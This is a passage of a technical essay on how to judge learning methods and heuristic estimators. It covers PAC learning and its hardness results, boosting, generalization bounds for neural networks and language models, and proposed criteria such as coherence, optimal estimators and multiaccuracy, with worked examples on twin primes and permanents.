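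Someone with an efficient learner for three-term formulas could draw these examples at random and demand an error smaller than the probability of any single example. A formula that accurate must classify every example correctly, so the learner would have solved the colouring problem. Efficient learning is therefore impossible unless randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check (R = NP), which few computer scientists expect.

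The difficulty disappears if the learner may answer in a different form. Any three-term formula is equivalent to a list of clauses with at most three conditions each, just as "(a and b) or c" is equivalent to "(a or c) and (b or c)", and Valiant already had an efficient method for learning such lists. With 20 variables there are only 9,920 clauses to test, leaving out those that mention a variable twice, so the running time is feasible. But there are far more lists of clauses than three-term formulas, so the finite-class bound rises nearly a hundredfold, to about 137,600 examples.

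Pitt and Valiant found something similar for rules like "it is an elephant if it has at least 5 of these 12 features". Finding such a rule is hard when every feature must count fully or not at all. If the learner may give the features any weights, the rule becomes a half-space, which linear programming finds quickly. This complicates the advice to choose as narrow a class as one's beliefs allow, since a narrower class may take far longer to search.

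The proofs of these results use specially constructed distributions, so the same classes may be easy to learn on distributions that occur naturally. The difficulty also comes entirely from limited computing time. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, a learner could draw enough examples and quickly find a rule that fits them, and most reasonable classes would be learnable.

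### Learning and code-breaking

Some hardness results hold only when the learner must give its answer in a particular form, so another form might still help. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Kearns and Valiant used public-key cryptography to rule this out for several classes.

In a public-key system, Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, and keeps the decryption key secret. An eavesdropper, Eve, can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes. Each one gives her a labelled example of Alice's decryption rule, an encrypted text paired with its original. The rule is simple enough for a small circuit to compute. If Eve could learn it efficiently from examples, whatever form her version of it took, she could read Alice's mail. So if the system is secure, no efficient learner for such rules exists.

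Kearns and Valiant then found that this argument applies to classes as simple as Boolean formulas, finite automata (machines that read their input one symbol at a time with a fixed amount of memory) and threshold circuits of constant depth, which they describe as simplified neural networks. An efficient learner for any of these could break the RSA cryptosystem. For inputs and formulas of a given size, these classes are finite and have modest VC dimensions, so they would be learnable if the number of examples needed were the only consideration.

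The result holds even for a learner that does only slightly better than guessing. Kearns and Valiant had asked whether a class that has such a "weak" learner must also have a good one. In 1990, Robert Schapire proved that it must, and his constructive proof gave a method for improving weak learners. Yoav Freund and Schapire later developed the method into AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm.

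AdaBoost runs the weak learner many times. After each run it increases the weight of the examples that the latest rule got wrong, which gives them more influence on the next rule. The final classifier is a weighted vote of all the rules. If every rule is right at least 55% of the time on its own weighted version of the examples, the vote's error on the sample after T rounds is at most e^(−0.005T), which is below 1% after a thousand rounds. The method relies on the requirement that a learner succeed on every distribution, because each reweighting creates a new one. Boosted decision trees remain a standard choice for tabular data.

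### Networks that fit random labels

The criterion has been much less informative about neural networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. They then replaced every training label with a random one and retrained the same networks with the same settings. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so accuracy on new images can only be about 10%. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly by networks trained without the usual measures against overfitting.

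| Network | Parameters | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. The networks fitted the training set even when random noise replaced the images.

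A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the sample size and δ is the same for both Inception runs. It has to hold for every distribution, including the one with random labels, where the gap between training and test error is about 90 percentage points. It therefore cannot rule out a 90-point gap on the true labels, where the actual gap was 14 points. Parameter counts also don't explain the differences between the three networks, which have similar numbers of parameters but test accuracy ranging from 52% to 86%.

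One might reply that training reaches only a small part of the class, and that this smaller class is the one to measure. But the same training procedure also reached networks that fit random labels. Another possible explanation is regularization, which means discouraging complicated rules even at some cost in fit. Zhang and colleagues tested this by switching the usual regularizers on and off. With random cropping and a penalty on large weights, Inception's test accuracy was 89.05%, only about three points better than without them. (Regularization was not always irrelevant: AlexNet failed to fit the random labels when the penalty on large weights was on.)

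None of this contradicts the theorems. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that finite VC dimension is necessary for a *guarantee* covering all distributions, but a learner without that guarantee may still do well on photographs. The theory doesn't apply to the case people most want to understand. The paper also gives a simple argument that classical bounds cannot be extended to cover it. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, even the best possible rule is wrong on 10% of new cases. A network that fits its training labels perfectly has a sample error of zero, so the gap between its sample error and its error on new cases is at least 10 points, however much data it has seen. A bound on this gap that shrinks towards zero with more data therefore cannot hold for such a network.

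Many researchers now think that when many networks fit the training data perfectly, training tends to pick a smooth or otherwise simple one. They often call this a form of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theory links error to the simplicity of a *class* of rules, and that they know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single rule. Preferring smooth rules helps only if the problems people pose tend to have smooth solutions. That may well be true, but it is an assumption about the problems, and appealing to Occam's razor doesn't justify it.

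In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter identified a deeper obstacle. The classical proofs rely on uniform convergence, which requires every rule's error on the sample to be close to its true error. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed problems in which the learned rule is nearly always right on new cases, but for each training sample there is another, equally probable sample on which the rule is wrong in almost every case. Uniform convergence therefore fails even if the class contains only the rules that training produces, so choosing a smaller class does not make this kind of proof work.

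### Bounds that are not vacuous

A bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than guessing. The PAC-Bayes approach has been the most successful way of avoiding vacuous bounds for neural networks. It is easiest to explain for a finite class. The earlier proof divided the allowed failure probability δ equally among all the rules. One can instead give each rule h a share δP(h), where the weights P(h) add up to 1 and are chosen before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's true error exceeds its sample error by at most √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/2m).

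The weights P act as a Bayesian prior, but nobody has to believe them, because the bound holds for any P. It is tight only when P gives the chosen rule a large weight. A common choice is to favor rules with short descriptions, giving a rule that takes b bits to write down a weight of about 2^(−b).

For the Inception network above, with 50,000 training images and 32 bits per parameter, this formula limits the gap to about 1,900 percentage points, which is useless. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points with 95% confidence would require describing the whole network in about 1,400 bits.

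The full PAC-Bayes theorem applies to a rule that draws its parameters at random from a distribution for each prediction. If a network still works after small random changes to its parameters, they don't need to be precise, and the bound improves. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) searched directly for the distribution with the best bound and obtained non-vacuous guarantees for networks with millions of parameters trained on only tens of thousands of examples.

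Their guarantees cover the randomized network, not the one that ordinary training produces. This limitation is common. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that an earlier bound for the language model LLaMA2 holds for a version with parameters rounded to 2 bits each, and may not hold for the original.

Language models add another difficulty, because the words in a document are not independent. Treating whole documents as the examples solves this, but leaves modern models with hundreds of times more parameters than examples. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, report that earlier bounds of this kind required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely impaired it. They instead work with single tokens (words or parts of words), and ask how well the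 model would predict each token if it were redrawn with the preceding text unchanged.

In one worked example, the model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens, and each parameter is stored in 3 bits. The training loss is about 2 nats per token, and the bound guarantees that the expected loss is at most about 1.8 nats higher, or 3.8 in total. A loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for the training loss and 50,000 for a random guess. The bound gets tighter as models grow, because the loss varies less from token to token and the parameters tolerate more rounding. But it averages over contexts that were already in the training text, so it doesn't cover performance on new documents.

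Other bounds are only just non-vacuous. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, where random guessing would score 15.62 and the model's measured loss was 7.37. The bound is equivalent to choosing uniformly among about 29,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for guessing and about 165 for the measured loss. With a calibration set of 32,000 instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, against 17.97 for guessing.

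The most useful recent result concerns fine-tuning. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. If the original model was fixed in advance, only the change to it needs describing. To keep that description short, they trained an ordinary "teacher" model, taught a "student" with very few adjustable parameters to imitate it, and then rounded those parameters to five possible values. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

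By their formula, with 456,285 mathematics questions and 64 answers sampled per question, a change that takes 5,000 bits to describe lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 7 percentage points. In all four domains they tested, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11 points of the student's measured accuracy and 9–51 points above that of the original model. The guarantee applies to a useful system, but it holds only if the original model did not see the same questions during its own training, which is hard to check for public data.

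Choosing P well matters most when examples are scarce. Suppose someone picks the best 20-token prompt for a language model by trying candidates on 100 examples. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and equal weights for all prompts, the formula allows a gap of 105 percentage points at 95% confidence, which rules nothing out. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) proposes more informative priors for this problem. If the prior gave each token of the chosen prompt a probability of 1/8 on average, the limit would fall to 47 points, which is still loose but informative.

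A much simpler way to get a guarantee for one finished model is to test it on examples that weren't used to train it. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to a single rule, so the bound doesn't depend on the size of the class. With 4,096 fresh questions, the true accuracy is at most 1.9 points below the measured one, with 95% confidence. This is tighter than any of the bounds above and works for any model. The more elaborate bounds are meant to allow all the data to be used for training and to explain why a model that fits its training data should do well elsewhere. As a practical assurance, they have not replaced the test set. Sterkenburg and colleagues likewise note that people who design learning algorithms don't use the classical bounds directly, because those bounds are loose and the capacity of a neural network is hard to determine.

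### Guarantees when the distribution changes

All of these guarantees, including the one from a test set, assume that later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. If the distribution changes by a limited amount, the error rate can rise only by a limited amount. Suppose a rule is wrong about 5% of one island's papayas, and on a second island each kind of papaya tastes the same and is at most three times as common. The rule is then wrong about at most 15% of the second island's papayas, because the kinds it gets wrong are at most three times as common there. To use this argument, someone must know that the factor is at most three. If the second island has a kind that never grew on the first, no factor bounds the increase, and the rule could be wrong about every papaya of that kind.

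The examples need not be strictly independent either. Aaronson mentions a result that a form of PAC learning remains possible when each example depends on the one before it, as in a Markov chain. However, it isn't enough for every group of ten examples, or of any other fixed size, to be independent.

Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds for the fine-tuned language model fail if the tasks in use come from a different distribution. They also exclude environments that change over time, such as live online tools. They propose collecting labelled examples from the new distribution. Since the model was chosen without using those examples, the penalty for description length disappears and only the Hoeffding term remains. The guarantee under the new distribution therefore comes from a new test set, not from the original training data.

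### A checklist for other criteria

The record of PAC learning suggests five things to look for in any relativized success criterion.

1. **It is precise.** Two people who know the mathematics should agree on whether a method meets it. The PAC definition achieves this by fixing the order in which the learner, the distribution and the target are chosen.
2. **Something useful meets it.** No learner could succeed on every possible labelling. Restricting the class and allowing for ε and δ made the demand one that simple methods, such as deleting violated conditions, could satisfy.
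3. **It ranks methods.** The criterion separates empirical risk minimization from its opposite. Bounds based on the size of the class could not separate a network that had learned to recognize ships from one that had memorized random labels.
4. **It allows proofs of impossibility.** Pitt, Kearns and Valiant could show that no efficient learner exists for certain classes, given standard assumptions about computation, because the definition covers every possible algorithm.
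5. **Its guarantees are informative at realistic sizes.** A bound of 532 examples for a conjunction is useful. A bound of 1,900 percentage points on a network's error is true and worthless, and it took decades of further work to find better ones for even a few large networks.

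## Judging estimates by their average error over a distribution

Heuristic estimators do not choose from a hypothesis class, so a success criterion for them has to fix something else. Of the several criteria researchers have proposed, the one worked out in most detail fixes a distribution of expressions and requires the estimator's errors to average to zero over that distribution.

### A test built from trusted arguments

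Christiano and colleagues made the earliest proposal in 2022, when they defined heuristic estimators. They suggested testing estimators on quantities for which mathematicians already have a convincing heuristic argument. For example, one test could use the number of twin primes below N = 2²⁵⁶, together with the argument that leads to the estimate 2C₂N/ln²N. To pass, an estimator must return the expected estimate when given some translation of the argument into its formal language. It must also keep returning roughly that estimate no matter what other arguments people add, including arguments chosen to mislead it.

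An argument can be misleading even if every step is correct. In the earlier example, the estimate for the sum of twenty square-root digits starts at 90, and the true sum is 78. Nine of the digits are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. Someone who submits correct calculations of only those nine raises the estimate to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, while someone who submits only the other eleven lowers it to 58.5.

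Christiano and colleagues therefore build the test from estimates that experts would be very surprised to see revised. A large change to the twin prime estimate would be a major event in number theory, so they treat any argument that produces one as probably spurious. They use this rule in place of a definition of "spurious argument", which they do not have, and it could fail an estimator for a correct revision. If someone had compiled the test before anyone knew the algebraic identity behind a³ + b³ = c³, it might have included the prediction that this equation has infinitely many solutions. An estimator that correctly dropped the prediction when given the identity would have failed that item.

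A designer could make an estimator pass any finite list of test items by writing the answers into its code. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to score estimators on similar examples that the designer hasn't seen, and they planned to keep a large private collection. Unlike a machine learning test set, this collection could not provide a numerical guarantee, because nobody has specified the distribution that heuristic arguments come from.

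Experts have to choose the test items and also decide how far each estimate may shift in response to new arguments. For example, the function SHA-256 scrambles its input into 256 bits, and a simple heuristic argument puts the probability that a random input produces 256 zeros at 2⁻²⁵⁶. People can easily find arguments that shift this figure by around 2⁻²⁵⁶, but an argument that shifted it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in code-breaking. The test depends on what mathematicians currently find convincing, so it can compare two estimators only as precisely as the experts agree.

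### Six coherence properties

Alongside the test, Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that they think any reasonable estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. This is linearity.
- Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator has.
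- Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change it either.
- The estimator follows the presumption of independence.

The presumption of independence and the property about irrelevant arguments are informal because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related.

These properties are easy to violate. Christiano and colleagues describe an estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best bounds. Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. A sensible estimate for AB is 1/4. The midpoint estimator returns 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the products provably add up to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and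 the rest equal 0.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, which tracks selected correlations through a circuit, often estimates probabilities as below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a later algorithm from Eric Neyman's thesis. The algorithm treats linearity and respect for proofs as constraints on the estimates for a boolean circuit, and successfully uses linear programming to find estimates that satisfy them all. However, uninformative arguments change its answers.

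Coherence does not depend on a distribution or a limit on computing time, but it only requires estimates to be consistent with each other, not close to the truth. A person's probabilities for tomorrow's weather can be perfectly consistent and still be poor forecasts.

### Statements that are true in most cases

Computer scientists had already combined reasoning with a distribution in a different setting. In the 1990s, Roni Khardon and Dan Roth proposed in *Learning to Reason* that a reasoning program should learn from its environment instead of being given a finished list of facts, and should be judged by how well it then answers questions. Leslie Valiant's *Robust Logics* (2000) then gave a precise account, which later authors call PAC semantics, of reasoning from premises that are only mostly true.

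In ordinary logic, a valid statement is true in every possible case. In PAC semantics, cases are drawn from a distribution, and a statement is (1 − ε)-valid if it is true with probability at least 1 − ε. Suppose a conclusion follows from ten premises, each 0.99-valid. The conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. By the union bound, this happens with probability at most 0.1, so the conclusion is 0.9-valid.

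The presumption of independence gives almost the same figure, 0.99¹⁰ or about 90.4%. With 100 premises, though, it gives about 37%, while the PAC guarantee falls to zero. The guarantee cannot be any higher, because in a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, the statement that any given ticket loses is 99% valid, but the conclusion that every ticket loses is never true.

The three-input circuit discussed earlier shows how weak the guarantee can be. Each of its two AND gates outputs 0 in 5/8 of cases, and whenever both output 0, so does the circuit. The two error rates of 3/8 add up to 3/4, so the statement "the output is 0" is at least 25% valid. Presuming independence at every gate gives an estimate of 53%, which is closer to the true figure of 75% but comes with no guarantee.

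People can learn from examples which premises are mostly true. If a premise were less than 99% valid, it would have less than a 1% chance of holding in 459 random cases in a row. Someone who can observe cases in full can check the conclusion directly, so reasoning is more useful when each observation is incomplete, as when every medical record lacks some tests. Brendan Juba studied this situation in *Implicit Learning of Common Sense for Reasoning* (2013). His method looks for a short proof of the conclusion in each partial record, using what is known in that record, and counts how often it finds one, without having to write down general rules.

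PAC semantics judges a statement by how often it holds over a distribution of cases. The reasoner need not know the distribution as long as examples from it are available. This suits a circuit with random inputs, but not a single mathematical statement. "There are infinitely many twin primes" is simply true or false, with no distribution of cases over which it could hold 99% of the time. To judge an estimate of a fixed quantity by how often it is right, someone has to place the quantity in a population of similar ones.

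### The best estimate that limited computing time allows

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) uses a bet to explain what a probability can mean for a fixed mathematical fact. A friend sees a car with the number plate 7614829 and offers odds of ten to one that the number is not prime. A random number of that size is prime with probability about 0.06. This number is odd and is not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, giving about 22%. Betting that the number is prime is worthwhile if the chance is above 1 in 11. The bet loses, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099, but it was still a good bet. The number plate gave all the information needed to settle the question, and the bettor lacked only the time to calculate.

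Kosoy's criterion applies to a population of questions, such as "is x prime?" for x drawn at random, with a number k that measures the size of the questions. An estimator is optimal if it runs in time polynomial in k and its average squared error exceeds that of any other polynomial-time algorithm by at most a small margin. In the basic version, the margin must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other inverse power of k as k grows.

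Suppose x is a random whole number from 1 to 100, and an estimator that is given only its last digit must estimate the probability that x is prime. Six of the ten numbers ending in 7 are prime, so the best estimate for them is 0.6. The best estimate is 0.7 for numbers ending in 3, 0.5 for those ending in 1 or 9, 0.1 for those ending in 2 or 5, and 0 for the rest. These estimates have an average squared error of 0.113, compared with 0.1875 for always answering 0.25, the overall share of primes.

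When an estimator sees only a number's last digit, its best estimate of the probability that the number is prime depends on the population. Six of the ten numbers up to 100 that end in 7 are prime, so the best estimate for 97 is 0.6. If x runs up to a million, about 20% of the numbers that end in 7 are prime, and the best estimate for 97 drops to about 0.2.

Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under certain conditions they are well calibrated, so among the questions given estimates between 0.2 and 0.3, the share with the answer yes tends to lie between 20% and 30%. If two events cannot both happen, adding their optimal estimates gives an optimal estimate for either happening. Kosoy also proves the presumption of independence for one situation in which two events are independent as far as any efficient algorithm can tell. There, multiplying their optimal estimates gives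 an optimal estimate for both happening.

An optimal estimator can be uninformative. If, as cryptographers believe, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, one can use them to construct yes-or-no questions that no efficient program answers better than a coin flip. Always answering 1/2 is then optimal. The agnostic PAC guarantee has the same limitation, since it compares a learner only with the best rule in the class.

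Kosoy notes a close connection between agnostic PAC learning and the proof that optimal estimators exist. The proof applies when an efficient program can generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. The estimator generates a sample of these questions, runs every program up to a certain length on all of them, and answers the original question with the program that had the lowest average squared error. This is empirical risk minimization with short programs as the hypothesis class. The construction is impractical because even with programs of at most 20 bits, less than three characters of text, it uses 160,000 sample questions and more than 300 billion test runs.

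Outside such cases, an optimal estimator may not exist. Kosoy proves that some problems have none when the estimator receives no advice. If it may receive a short string of advice for each problem size, an optimal estimator exists for any population of questions, but only because the advice can be the best program, even if nobody can find that program.

Under this criterion, how good an estimator is depends on the distribution of questions and the limit on computing time. The criterion suits a question like "is 7614829 prime?", which anyone could settle in a predictable amount of time. Kosoy doubts that people can meaningfully assign a probability to "there are no odd perfect numbers", since no one knows how long it would take to settle such a bet. Arguments also play no role in this criterion. The search over programs selects an estimator because it did well on past questions, which is the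 inductive kind of support that Christiano and colleagues hoped to avoid.

### Errors that the estimator could have corrected

A Bayesian reasoner who expects to raise an estimate after reading a report tomorrow should raise it today. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues explored the analogous proposal that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They call this the principle of unpredictable errors, and they tried two ways of making it precise.

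The first uses the estimator's own estimates. Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The iterated estimation property requires

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, suppose someone asks the estimator to estimate what its answer will be once it has the calculation of the digit for 101. It should return its current estimate, 90, because the digit could be anything from 0 to 9 and the possible changes to the estimate average to zero.

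A stronger property, error orthogonality, also rules out errors that the estimator could predict from its estimate of something else. For any expressions X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π, it requires

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Let X be the sixth digit of the square root of 101. An estimator that uses the calculated value of X can be wrong only about the other nineteen digits, and X provides no information about those. An estimator that ignores it and stays at 90 tends to be too low when X is high and too high when X is low. Averaged over the ten possible values of X, its error multiplied by X is 8.25. Adding X − 4.5 to its estimate would bring this average to zero.

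Both properties are appealing, but they do little to identify a good estimator. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by special-casing expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning G(Y | Π′), even if it reasons poorly about everything else. An estimator that returns 0 for every expression satisfies both properties, though it violates the requirement to estimate constants correctly. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the new properties add anything to linearity and respect for proofs.

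The properties are also hard to use. Even the simplest equation they imply requires G to estimate an expression that contains G's own code, so they give little guidance to someone still designing G about what it should return for a simple sum. An estimator may also meet a standard defined only relative to its own estimates and still be consistently wrong.

### Accuracy

The other approach replaces the outer G with an average over a known distribution. Fix a distribution D over expressions Y, and a predictor X, which is any rule that assigns a number to each expression. An estimator f is X-accurate over D if the average of

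(Y − f(Y)) × X

over D is zero. In other words, its errors are uncorrelated with X. If the average were positive, the estimates would tend to be too low where X is high, and someone who knew X could improve them.

Two choices of X are especially useful. If X is always 1, the condition is that the errors average to zero. If X is f itself, the estimator is self-accurate, meaning that multiplying all its estimates by a constant cannot reduce its average squared error. An estimator that is accurate for every predictor in a set is multiaccurate for that set. Christiano and colleagues took the term from research on algorithmic fairness, where it describes predictions that pass a given collection of statistical tests for bias.

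Their example is the family of expressions 2c₁ + 3c₂, where D draws c₁ and c₂ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. These expressions are trivial to calculate, so we can easily compare estimators that ignore part of the expression.

| Estimator | 1-accurate | c₁-accurate | Self-accurate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | yes | 13 |
| 3c₂ | yes | no | yes | 4 |
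| 2c₁ | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| 2c₁ + 1 | no | yes | no | 10 |
| 2c₁ + 6c₂ | yes | yes | no | 9 |
| 2c₁ + 3c₂ | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

The estimator 3c₂ has an error of 2c₁. Multiplied by c₁, this error averages to 2, so the estimator is not c₁-accurate. Adding 2c₁ corrects it. The estimator 2c₁ ignores c₂ but is accurate for all three predictors in the table, even though its average squared error is more than twice that of 3c₂. The constant 0 is 1-accurate and self-accurate. Accuracy requires an estimator to make full use of certain information, which the choice of predictors determines, but it does not require the errors to be small.

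### Merging arguments by linear regression

An estimator f is multiaccurate for a set of predictors exactly when adding multiples of those predictors to f cannot reduce its average squared error. Linear regression finds the linear combination of the predictors with the lowest average squared error, so this combination is multiaccurate. It is also self-accurate, and no other linear combination of the predictors is multiaccurate.

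So regression appears to settle how to combine several arguments into one estimate, which the coherence properties left open. Suppose Y = c₁ + c₂ + c₃, with each term drawn independently as before. One argument calculates X₁ = c₁ + c₂, and another calculates X₂ = c₂ + c₃. Adding the two results counts c₂ twice, and using only one leaves out a term. Either way, the average squared error is 1. Regression gives each result a weight of 2/3, which reduces this error to 1/3.

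The weights depend on how much the two arguments overlap. If they had nothing in common, each would have a weight of 1, and if they were identical, the weights would have to add up to 1. Here the overlap is the single term c₂. In realistic cases, though, the overlap can be very hard to calculate.

Christiano and colleagues demonstrate this with the average product of n jointly normal random variables with mean zero. A theorem that Leon Isserlis published in 1918 gives this average in terms of the covariances, which measure how strongly each pair of variables varies together. Four variables can be divided into pairs in three ways: 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, or 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Multiplying the two covariances in each division and adding the three products gives the average. If every covariance is 0.5, the average is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, whereas presuming that the variables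 are independent gives 0.

There are about 3.2 × 10²³ ways to pair off 40 variables, so nobody can add up all the terms. A heuristic argument can cover some of them. For example, it can split the variables into ten groups of four and consider only pairings within groups. Multiplying ten sums of three terms each covers 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pairings at once. A different grouping gives a different partial sum.

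They let D draw every covariance independently from the standard normal distribution. Over this distribution, each such partial sum is 1-accurate and self-accurate. Two partial sums combine as in the example with c₁, c₂ and c₃, with pairings in place of terms. If each covers a million pairings and they share 500,000, each gets a weight of 2/3. Finding the weights therefore requires counting the shared pairings.

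Christiano and colleagues prove that this counting is #P-hard. The class #P consists of problems that ask how many solutions something has, and researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve the hardest of them. The proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses with three conditions each, such as "a or b or not c". It constructs one partial sum whose pairings correspond to the ways of setting the variables true or false, and another whose pairings correspond to the ways of satisfying each clause. Each clause has seven, since only one of the eight settings of its three variables fails. The pairings that the two sums share correspond to the settings that make the whole formula true, so anyone who could count them could count the formula's solutions. Anyone who had the exact regression weights could also calculate that count.

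Assuming #P-hard problems have no efficient solution, this rules out an efficient linear merge, but not a nonlinear one. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no merge of any kind is both efficient and accurate, but they haven't proved it.

### Settling for approximate accuracy

PAC learning is possible because ε and δ allow for small errors, so the natural next step is to relax accuracy in the same way. Christiano and colleagues define an approximate version of accuracy in which the errors may correlate with each predictor up to a limit set by ε, and the method may fail with probability δ. They call their δ "somewhat analogous" to the one in PAC learning, but here failure comes from the estimating algorithm's own random choices rather than from an unlucky sample.

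The algorithm estimates the overlap between two partial sums by drawing random pairings from one and checking what fraction also belong to the other. It then runs the regression with these estimates. The method works for any number of partial sums, but it slows down sharply when some are nearly redundant. If two partial sums each cover a million pairings and share all but one, the relevant term in the bound on the number of samples is about 10²⁴.

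If only two partial sums are nearly identical, one of them can be dropped, but with many partial sums the redundancy may be spread across all of them, leaving no obvious candidate to drop. Christiano and colleagues think that ridge regression, a variant that penalizes large weights, would keep the running time manageable, but that the result might not be self-accurate. They require self-accuracy because their approximate condition allows more error for estimators with larger outputs, so without it an estimator could easily meet the condition by adding enough random noise. Whether an efficient method exists for every case is an open question.

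### An accurate estimator that gives impossible answers

The permanent of a square grid of numbers is a sum with one product for each way of choosing an entry from every row so that no two are in the same column. Each product multiplies the chosen entries together. For the grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. In 1979, Valiant proved that calculating permanents is #P-hard, even if every entry is 0 or 1.

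Christiano and colleagues consider three estimates based on the presumption of independence. The row-sum estimate presumes that the choices of column in different rows are independent. For a 2 × 2 grid, it is half the product of the two row sums. The column-sum estimate does the same with columns. The matrix-sum estimate presumes that both rows and columns are independent, and for a 2 × 2 grid it is an eighth of the square of the total. Merging the three by regression is computationally easy. If D draws every entry from the standard normal distribution, their formula for the merged estimate on a 2 × 2 grid simplifies to row estimate + column estimate − matrix estimate + 1/2.

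They also describe a more intuitive merge for grids with no negative entries. It multiplies the matrix estimate by two corrections, one for the entries having to come from different rows and one for the same constraint on columns. This gives row estimate × column estimate ÷ matrix estimate. The table compares the two merges on two grids.

| | Rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) | Rows (4, 0) and (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
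| True permanent | 10 | 0 |
| Row-sum estimate | 10.5 | 0 |
| Column-sum estimate | 12 | 0 |
| Matrix-sum estimate | 12.5 | 2 |
| Regression merge | 10.5 | −1.5 |
| Multiplicative merge | 10.08 | 0 |

A grid with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent, so −1.5 is impossible. Yet the regression merge satisfies the accuracy conditions over D. The multiplicative merge does not, and it is undefined for some grids in D because the matrix estimate can be zero.

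The multiplicative merge also fails on a distribution that suits it better, the sixteen 2 × 2 grids of 0s and 1s. Their permanents add up to 8, but the merged estimates add up to only about 6.6, counting the estimate for the all-zero grid as 0. Multiplying every estimate by 1.22 would make the errors average to zero, but it would also change the estimate for the grid of four 1s from 2, which is exactly right, to 2.44.

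One could satisfy both the accuracy conditions and common sense by cheating, with an estimator that returns one fixed positive number for every grid with no negative entries and uses a suitably adjusted regression for the others. Christiano and colleagues think such an estimator could be accurate, but they reject it because it ignores all three arguments where common sense is most informative. Accuracy allows only corrections that add to or subtract from an estimate, whereas many good heuristic arguments, including the twin prime corrections, multiply it.

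### Who chooses the distribution and the predictors

The permanent example shows that accuracy can favour the wrong estimator even when everyone agrees on the distribution. Usually people have no reason to agree on one. For example, the number of twin primes below N is a single quantity, with no given distribution to average over.

Suppose we choose a gap k at random between 1 and N and count the pairs x and x + k that are both prime, with x up to N. For large N, the prime number theorem implies that the average count is about N/ln²N, which is also the estimate we get by presuming that the two numbers are prime independently. The estimate is therefore right on average over this distribution of gaps. But if k is odd, there is at most one pair, because one of the two numbers is even. If k is even, the average count is about 2N/ln²N, twice the estimate.

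The errors become visible if the set of predictors includes whether the gap k is even. To be accurate for that predictor, the estimator has to return about 0 for odd gaps and 2N/ln²N for even ones. Adding divisibility by 3 as a predictor lowers the estimate for a gap of 2 to about 1.5N/ln²N. Mathematicians make these same corrections to the twin prime estimate one at a time. The uncorrected estimate passes if the relevant predictor is missing, unless the distribution contains only even gaps.

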